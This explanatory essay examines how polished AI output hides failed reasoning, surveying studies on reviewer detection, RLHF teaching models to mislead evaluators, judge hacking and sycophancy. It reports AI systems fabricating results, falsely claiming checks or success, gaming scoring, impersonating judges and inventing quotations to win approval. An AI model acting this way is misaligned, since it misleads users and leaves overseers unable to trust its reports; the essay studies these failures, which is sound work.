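# When persuasive AI work hides failed reasoning

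## How a well-presented document can hide failed reasoning

Language models are programs that write in response to requests, after being trained on very large collections of text. People use them to produce work products, which are finished pieces of work that someone else will rely on, such as reports, legal briefs, computer programs and proofs. A work product's polish is everything about it that could change without changing the substance, such as fluent sentences, tidy headings and a confident tone. Language models easily produce polished work whether or not the reasoning is sound, so a reviewer who reads only the finished text may approve work that failed at an earlier step.

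Suppose a bicycle maker asks a language model whether to start selling cargo bikes. The model returns twelve pages with a summary, a table of competitors, a section on risks and a firm recommendation to enter the market. The recommendation rests on the claim that sales in the sector doubled in a year, from €200 million to €400 million. Both figures appear in a real trade publication, but the first covers only the first six months of the earlier year and the second covers all of the later year, so the sector may hardly have grown. Every later page builds on this claim, and nothing in the prose shows that it is weaker than the others.

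### Four kinds of failure

The broken step in the cargo-bike report is a number taken from the wrong place. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on whether AI saves time, Lijo (2026) tested whether reviewers catch mistakes like this. Lijo put planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted to see who notices, into some of a set of one-page briefs on three companies' quarterly accounts. The errors were figures from an earlier period, year-to-date totals, figures from another company, transposed digits and ratios with the wrong numerator. The reviewers were language models that could look up between one and nine lines of the accounts. They caught 89% of the figures taken from another company, which make the same number appear twice in the draft, but only 44–67% of the other kinds, which look normal unless checked against the accounts.

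A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist, and an unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim. The cargo-bike report might cite a survey that nobody conducted, or a real survey that counts all electric bicycles. Unsupported citations can appear alongside correct work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes AI systems that planned sound chemical syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that used different catalysts. A claim that matches its source can still be wrong because the source is out of date.

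An inference that does not follow is harder to spot than a false fact, since every fact around it may be true. Even if the cargo-bike market had doubled, for example, that would not show that a late entrant could make money in it. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a sound version and a flawed version of reports on ten complex questions. The flawed versions contained circular arguments or unsupported claims, but the structure was fluent in both. They gave the pairs to an existing AI reviewer, a language model that grades or criticises work. It scored the flawed versions only about 9% lower on average, and scored several of them higher than their sound counterparts.

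The remaining failure is reporting work that was not done. It arises mostly with agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as file readers and code runners. The software around an agent records its actions and their results, in order, in a trace. If the cargo-bike report contains the sentence "we checked these figures against company accounts" but the trace contains no step that opens any accounts, the sentence is false, even if it sounds plausible.

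How often these failures occur depends heavily on what people ask for. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 100 research tasks each. An AI judge, checked against human experts, reviewed the files from all 800 runs. In 77.5% of runs, the report drew a conclusion that the method did not support. In 72.1%, it described a procedure that differed from what the code did, and in 19%, a citation did not support its sentence. These rates are high, but most of the tasks were open-ended research with no right answer. In Lijo's much simpler task, the drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so the only errors to find were the planted ones.

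The model also affects how often some failures occur, but not others. Fei and colleagues found made-up results in 3 of every 100 runs with the best systems they tested and in 36 of every 100 with the worst. Unsupported conclusions appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight systems.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. A language model produces a reference from the same patterns as the rest of the sentence, so an author, a year and a title can fit together even when no such paper exists. A search for sales figures returns several numbers with similar labels, and a sentence containing the wrong one reads just as smoothly. According to Fei and colleagues, write-ups claim work that was never done because they follow the plan without being checked against the files from the run.

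Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, attribute such errors to models having no internal mechanism for verifying their text. That claim seems too strong for recent agents. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent's own review identified a serious flaw, but the final report kept the conclusion anyway. The agents could find the problem, but no step in the process required them to change the report. An agent trying to hide a flaw would probably not record it in its own review. This does not rule out deception in particular runs, however, and a few of the same agents did game the scoring of their tasks.

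### Polish as a signal of effort

Before language models, polished prose was some evidence of careful work, because it took time to write and someone who had spent that time had probably spent some on the content as well. Economists call this a costly signal, after Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. Such a signal works only while producing it takes good workers less effort than bad workers. If it becomes easy for everyone, bad workers will send it too.

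*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) describes how one such signal failed on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised the writer's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut would, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring because it correlated with effort, and effort correlated with finishing the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

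*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the complexity of the writing in preprints, measured by features such as sentence and word length, with whether a journal or conference later published them. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The study cannot show cause, and researchers with weaker results may have relied more on AI. It also inferred AI use from abstracts, its data end in June 2024, and complexity is only a rough measure of polish. Whatever the cause, readers who treat complex prose as a sign of quality will tend to misjudge AI-assisted papers.

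Readers can adapt as polished writing becomes easier to produce. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, examined 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. At the start of that period, a paper whose abstract was one standard deviation richer in elaborate general vocabulary scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher. By the end, that advantage had disappeared (−0.015). Because the papers had changed too, Zheng compared the human reviews with AI reviews of papers from the same years, all generated in early 2025 with one prompt. The weight the AI reviews gave to elaborate vocabulary barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. The human reviewers therefore seem to have stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary once it became easy to produce. However, this finding covers only one cue, among specialists who regularly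 read AI-assisted text, and the same reviewers continued to reward varied sentence length.

A reviewer who discounts polish avoids being misled by it but still lacks the information that polish used to provide. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) takes from earlier work three qualities that make a signal look costly: it is hard to fake, it takes some sacrifice to produce, and the receiver can verify it. Fluent text is no longer hard to fake and no longer takes sacrifice to produce, so the reviewer is left with whatever can be checked in the document.

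### Review as a detection problem

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat human oversight of AI as a detection problem, using the theory that psychologists apply to people watching for a faint target. A reviewer likewise has to detect which drafts are flawed, and accepts or rejects each one. The catch rate is the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer rejects. The false approval rate, which papers often call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts as right. Rejecting a sound draft is a false alarm.

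Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts, 20 of them flawed, and a reviewer passes all 80 sound ones. With a catch rate of 70%, the reviewer stops 14 flawed drafts and accepts 6. The false approval rate is 30% (6 of the 20 flawed drafts), but only 7% of the accepted drafts are flawed (6 of 86). Now suppose better polish cuts the catch rate to 50%, and a better model later produces fewer flawed drafts.

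| Drafts | Flawed, of 100 | Catch rate | Flawed drafts accepted | Flawed share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 70% | 6 | 7% |
| More polish, same substance | 20 | 50% | 10 | 11% |
| Better model, same polish | 5 | 50% | 2.5 on average | under 3% |

If *p* is the share of drafts that are flawed and *q* is the catch rate, flawed and accepted drafts make up *p*(1 − *q*) of the total. The two factors, *p* and 1 − *q*, can move in opposite directions. In the last row, the improvement in the model outweighs the loss in checking, because with only 5 flawed drafts, even a reviewer who read nothing would let through fewer than the original 6. If the better model had instead produced 10 flawed drafts and the catch rate had fallen to 40%, 6 would have passed, the same as before.

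Assuming a 70% catch rate may be too optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, reviewers would accept about 11 flawed drafts and 72 sound ones from the original 100, so 13% of the accepted work would be flawed.

If such reviewers were simply stricter, they would catch more flawed work but also reject more sound work. Detection theory separates sensitivity, how well someone can tell flawed work from sound, from the criterion, how much evidence they need before objecting. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out the standard measure of sensitivity, which converts the catch rate and the false alarm rate into positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. For the EduPanel experts it comes to about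 1.1. At that sensitivity, raising the catch rate to 70% by strictness alone would mean rejecting about 27% of sound work. To catch that many flaws without rejecting so much sound work, reviewers have to get better at telling the two apart, which usually means having something to check besides the prose.

The catch rate can also fall because flaws become rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how people searching a display miss a target more often when targets seldom appear, an effect also found in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of all trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Total misses still fell, from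 about 3.5 per hundred trials to 0.3. Looking for a shape differs from following an argument, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of any such effect in document review.

Paying reviewers for accuracy can also discourage careful checking. If an AI system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who is paid for accurate results earns nearly full pay without checking anything. Extending work by Bastani and Cachon, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping the reviewer working grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

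Some reduction in checking is sensible. Lijo considers a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate and weighs checking time against the harm of a missed error. If finding a flaw takes five minutes on average and missing one is as bad as losing ten hours, the reviewer should check until about 0.85% of accepted drafts contain errors, whether the AI gets 20% or 5% of its drafts wrong. The better model saves checking time but doesn't improve the accepted work until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

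A reviewer who underestimates the error rate may check too little to catch mistakes. In Lijo's experiment, 12 of every 40 briefs contained a planted error. AI reviewers that were told the true rate, 30%, let none through. Those that were told a false rate of 3% let through 9 of the 12, and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure whenever they opened a line that exposed it. The test covered a single model with the costs written into its instructions, and Lijo varied the drafter's reputation, not its polish. Still, the results show that reviewers can catch far fewer errors simply because they look less, without any loss of ability.

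Easier drafting also increases the number of documents. If the better model writes 400 drafts where the weaker one wrote 100, and 20 of the 400 are flawed, a reviewer who catches half of the flawed drafts still accepts 10. That matches the number of flawed drafts accepted from the weaker model when its drafts were polished, but the 10 are now spread among 390 accepted documents, and the reviewer has four times as much to read.

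## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

How a developer trains a model affects how many flaws reviewers catch in its drafts. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Having people rate every output would cost too much, so they rate a sample, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they look right, this training could make such answers more common.

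### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is whether the answer is correct, as experts with unlimited time would judge it. The human reward is one person's judgment under time pressure. The training reward is the reward model's score, which imitates that person's judgment and is the only one of the three that affects what the language model learns.

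Suppose people rate answers to questions about a long article, and they tend to approve answers that quote it because they rarely have time to check the quotations. The reward model learns from their ratings to score answers with quotations higher, and training then produces more of these answers, whether or not the quotations are real. Inventing a quotation is often easier than finding the right answer, so invented quotations become more common. New readers approve more of the trained model's answers for the same reason the raters did, even if no more of the answers are right.

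The last step can fail, because people don't share every weakness of a training reward. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that was trained on an automatic word-overlap score. Its score went up, but its summaries became barely readable, which any reader could see. Training misleads people only when it exploits a weakness that they share with the reward model. A shared weakness is likely when the reward model learned from people's verdicts, but researchers still need to test whether people are misled.

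Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far such a habit spreads. Let *p* be the share of drafts that show the habit before training. Give each draft a weight of e^(*βr*), where *r* is its score and *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of drafts with and without the habit, the share that show it after idealised training is

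*p m*₁ / (*p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀).

If half of the drafts contain invented quotations and training gives those drafts 1.5 times as much weight as the rest, their share rises from 50% to 60%. Doubling the training pressure squares the ratio to 2.25 (if all drafts of a kind score alike) and raises their share to 69%. If drafts without invented quotations get more weight, the same pressure makes invented quotations rarer.

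Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimising for human approval increases or decreases sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions, and corrections scored higher on the rest. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several drafts, sycophancy rose on the first group of questions and fell on the second.

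### Why hard-to-check tasks should be worst

On a hard-to-check task, judging an answer takes a reviewer nearly as much skill or time as producing it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them right, and a reviewer approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60 in all. If the model makes its wrong answers convincing enough that 65% of them pass, it gains 12 or 13 approvals. To gain as many through accuracy, it would have to correct 31 of its 50 wrong answers, because the reviewer already approved 40% of them. On an easy task, where the reviewer approves 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, correcting 13 or 14 would produce the same gain.

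If *c* is the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the reviewer approves and *f* the false approval rate, total approval is *ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*. Approval exceeds accuracy by (1 − *c*)*f* − *c*(1 − *t*), which is at most 1 − *c*, the share of wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) uses this limit to predict which models are most exposed. A model that is nearly always right is less exposed because it has few wrong answers to make convincing.

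In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) apply the argument to AI safety research, which some developers hope to hand over to AI agents. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong, such as judging from a test of one AI system how another will behave. On such tasks, training on human ratings teaches a model to avoid the errors that raters notice, so the errors that remain are ones that later reviewers are also likely to miss.

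Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors after training even if no single error has become more convincing. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are flawed and reviewers would catch 14 of them. If training removes 12 of those 14 and none of the other 6, the catch rate falls from 70% to 25% (2 of the remaining 8), while reviewers still accept 6 flawed drafts. The drafts have improved, but passing review is now weaker evidence that a draft is sound. An experiment has to compare errors on the same questions to test whether training makes them more convincing.

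Bowkis and colleagues also argue that agents make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and that agents built from the same model tend to share their mistakes, so ten papers that agree may be little stronger evidence than one. Later experiments eventually disproved the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

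The evidence for this part of the case is weaker than the reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results and Ryan Greenblatt's account of AI systems overselling incomplete work are evidence of misleading behaviour, but they don't show whether reviewers would have missed it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

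### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers to measure people's verdicts before and after training. QuALITY consists of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. APPS consists of programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run it on set inputs and check its outputs. The models were Llama-2-7B for QuALITY and Deepseek-Coder-7B for APPS, both small and by now old.

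Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For APPS, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The substitute reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

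Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on inputs they chose. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False approval rate |
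|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 percentage points. The false approval rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the removal of easily caught errors can't explain the rise. On QuALITY, people guessing at random would approve half of the wrong answers. They approved slightly less than half before the model was trained and clearly more than half afterward.

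The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

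On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but people found the evidence it invented after training more convincing. In one case, it argued for a wrong answer about open-access publishing using long quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their causal errors were harder to spot.

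After training, the misleading programs were obscure rather than polished. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own shallow tests, which the programs often passed. For one problem, the original model wrote a clearly organised program that passed 58.3% of the official tests, and evaluators easily found the error. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluators' own.

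As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Accuracy rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. The comparison on QuALITY is slightly confounded because the control model's reward depended only on its chosen answer. The model's arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

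### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in this experiment's code, which they found when they set out to build on it. On QuALITY, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore judge whether the argument sounded right but not whether the story supported it.

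The language model received only the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. A model usually can't learn to answer correctly from such stories, but it can guess and learn to argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model favored one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

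They then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in longer texts, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Optimising the training reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup accuracy had stayed near 50%.

The original pattern seems to depend on the model or the wording of the instructions, as well as on the missing stories. When Chandna and colleagues removed the full stories again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as the training reward rising while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues made a looser claim, that approval rises without accuracy rising, and a model whose accuracy hardly changes could still fit it.

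Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, without human evaluators. The repaired model still answered incorrectly 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers are. The researchers also found milder problems in the APPS setup. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if those problems explained most of the effect on APPS.

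Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that cutting texts short is common in training software outside the richest companies. They had not prompted the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. They accepted that people can disagree about how strongly a setup must invite a behaviour before it counts as intended. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentions withholding the story, and that judges in the earlier experiments it follows had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

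The reply is reasonable if the experiment is a study of bad supervision. A person can read perhaps 750 words in three minutes, a fraction of a QuALITY passage. But that person can also search the passage for a quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. The experiment therefore trained the model under weaker supervision than the hurried people it meant to imitate would have given, which probably exaggerated the effect.

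Evaluators still approved more wrong answers from the trained models, on questions the models got wrong both before and after training, while trying at least as hard. The critique raises doubts about the cause, and about whether ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that can see the relevant material, would have a similar effect. It applies less to the APPS result, but that experiment was also the least like RLHF, because its training reward came from a pair of tests rather than a reward model.

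### Later tests

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also limited what raters knew, but in a way that resembles real customer ratings. Their shopping assistant had the specifications of three products, which the customer could learn only by asking. Raters judged the conversation before finding out whether the purchase met the customer's need. As Llama-2-7B trained on these ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value to customers fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. When raters saw the simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, satisfaction and real value both rose.

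Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate satisfaction told its customers. When a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after training. When the specifications did not mention the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The assistant's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same products suggested that its own estimates had changed less than its claims, and that it had mostly kept the information but stopped reporting it.

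Another model stood in for the human raters during this training, so these results don't measure how people rate. But as in the repaired QuALITY run, giving whoever supplies the reward the means to judge the answer made the training useful instead of harmful.

A reward for persuasion alone has a stronger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Qwen3 models earned reward only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, one model's invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Ordinary RLHF also rewards other qualities, so this setup is closer to a worst case.

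Most of the 2026 tests use approval from an AI judge, so they can't establish how people would react. But they use problems with known answers, which lets researchers compare approval with accuracy throughout training. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on grade-school maths problems, with each model judging its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou had the models answer without writing out their reasoning so that they would make plenty of errors. The 4-billion-parameter model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A control rewarded for correct answers became slightly more accurate and showed no such inflation in approval.

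In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) paired two smaller models with a range of judges on the same kind of problem. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not improve by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings tested. Some of the results appear below with Zhou's.

| Trained model | Judge | Answers the judge approved | Answers that were correct |
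|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (Zhou) | Itself | 72% → 94% | 21% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion (Wang) | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion (Wang) | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion (Wang) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The stronger judges came to approve fewer of the wrong answers, but even the best approved about half. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points. It made no detectable difference to the smaller model, so the judge may have had little to do with that model's lack of progress.

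Some of the wrong answers in these experiments could easily fool a person too. One of Wang's problems asks how many pictures three children drew. The trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. Zhou also found tidy solutions with bad arithmetic that fooled judges not used in training. A panel approved answers only when judges from three model families all agreed. It accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after.

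Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much more capable model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style maths. A weaker model, Flash Lite, acted as the judge and supplied the reward. Accuracy improved at first, peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. With a weaker judge, the fall began sooner. Training on approval can teach real skill for a while, but without an answer key a developer wouldn't know when to stop.

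Many of this model's tricks would not have fooled a person. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. As with the unreadable summaries, the training reward had a weakness that people probably don't share. A model's success at exploiting an AI judge is therefore only weak evidence that it would mislead human reviewers.

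Kenton and colleagues also tried adding a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady, while a model trained against the answer key peaked at 77.3%. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win through length alone, and against a weakened judge it invented quotations and bluffed. When they made the model set out its solutions in numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell rapidly.

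Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. The judge had approved 72% of wrong answers even when told to recalculate, and this change cut the figure to 1.2%. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem, so it is less useful on hard-to-check tasks, where reviewers most need help.

Training with a stricter AI judge, like training with a stricter human reviewer, makes models withhold some answers they know. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a demanding AI judge cut one model's wrong answers to factual questions from 31% to 2%. But models trained under strict judges withheld answers they knew on 20% to 44% of new questions.

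Weak tests may also become a poorer check as models improve. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong programs that pass weak tests, as in the APPS experiment. AI readers spotted the errors well when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written the programs. Two far stronger models were only somewhat better than chance at spotting errors in programs like those they write themselves. Because there were only two such models, this is at most a hint of a trend.

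On tasks that are easy to check, the problem can be small or absent. When Zhou let the models write out their reasoning, accuracy rose to between 76% and 88%, and approval exceeded it by only 9 to 13 percentage points. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), AI judges graded 100 short factual answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after. No judge accepted an answer that people had marked wrong.

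Training on preferences does not always push a model towards pleasing its raters. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 3.1 and 3.3, which differ only in this later stage of training. Sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold from 3.1 to 3.3. It rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, which other developers made by training Mistral-7B on preferences.

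## Experiments on how people judge fluent and confident AI output

A model's wrong answers do harm only when people accept them. To study when people do, researchers show them answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, and vary the length, tone, or accompanying explanations and sources. Most participants are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online and seldom know the subject.

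Expert reviewers miss most planted errors in human work too, so missed errors alone would not show that AI output is unusually deceptive. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine errors on average, and training made little difference. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent a paper on an invented drug trial, containing ten major errors, to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. 68% of those who replied did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

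Reviewers may notice more errors than they report, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the others. But reviewers who recommended accepting the invented trial identified only 17% of its major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejecting it. A useful experiment on AI output would therefore measure how much the false approval rate changes when the presentation changes.

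### Length and detail

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions, answered by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations were about 115 words and its short ones about 34, and some answers came with no explanation.

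The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher 54% of the time after reading long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was correct than the explanations readers saw. GPT-3.5's internal probabilities for its answers ranked such pairs correctly 75% of the time, while people who read its ordinary explanations did so 59% of the time. Those readers had little other information. When they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right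 on 39% of those questions.

These models are now old, but a more recent experiment is roughly comparable. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had solved four of them correctly and four incorrectly. People who saw its full reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. People who saw a summary accepted 66% and 51%. The direction matches the earlier result, but with only 25 people in each group, the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

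Neither experiment isolates the effect of polish, because a longer explanation also contains more claims. An expert could check those claims and might do better with the longer text.

### Confident and hedged wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence closely followed this wording, although the researchers had assigned it without regard to the model's confidence. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong. Readers' own answers to the questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell them what a better answer would be.

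The hedges in this experiment also changed the substance of the answers. When asked to sound unsure about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 invented a reason for doubt by saying the carts might move off in different directions.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who had been told to look facts up, reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones. When Hosking and colleagues checked a few dozen answers in each style themselves, they found the opposite pattern, with errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers and 12.5% of the cautious ones.

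The assertive answers were, however, less accurate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the comparison does not separate the effect of tone from that of content. Elaborate vocabulary did not hide errors in the same way. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at nearly the same rate in complex answers (4.4%) as in simple ones (5.1%), and the researchers' own check found fewer in the complex answers. Like the conference reviewers who stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary, these readers were not misled by every sign of polish.

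In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closest to changing only the tone. They took AI explanations of whether someone's conduct in a pictured scene was acceptable and swapped individual words, such as "perhaps" for "definitely". They also planted errors in most of the explanations. Each of 800 crowdworkers read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The share who said yes was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Readers' agreement with the verdict and their stated trust in the system hardly changed, so a survey about trust would not have shown the effect.

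It is less clear that confident wording made these readers worse at finding errors. The objection rates for the three tones average 46%, but readers objected to 58% of the flawed explanations, so the rates by tone seem to include sound explanations too. Confident wording may have made readers less likely to object to any explanation, sound or flawed. In detection theory, that would be a change in criterion rather than sensitivity.

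The kind of error affected readers' judgments more than the tone did. Readers objected to 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step, compared with 16% of sound explanations. On the standard measure of sensitivity, they scored about 1.5 for contradictions and half that for missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined ordinary explanations from six models. The exact rates may not apply to a financial report, because some of the planted omissions may have looked like steps too obvious to spell out, and moral verdicts have no agreed answer to check against. But readers who missed an error later trusted the system about as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

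### Attached explanations

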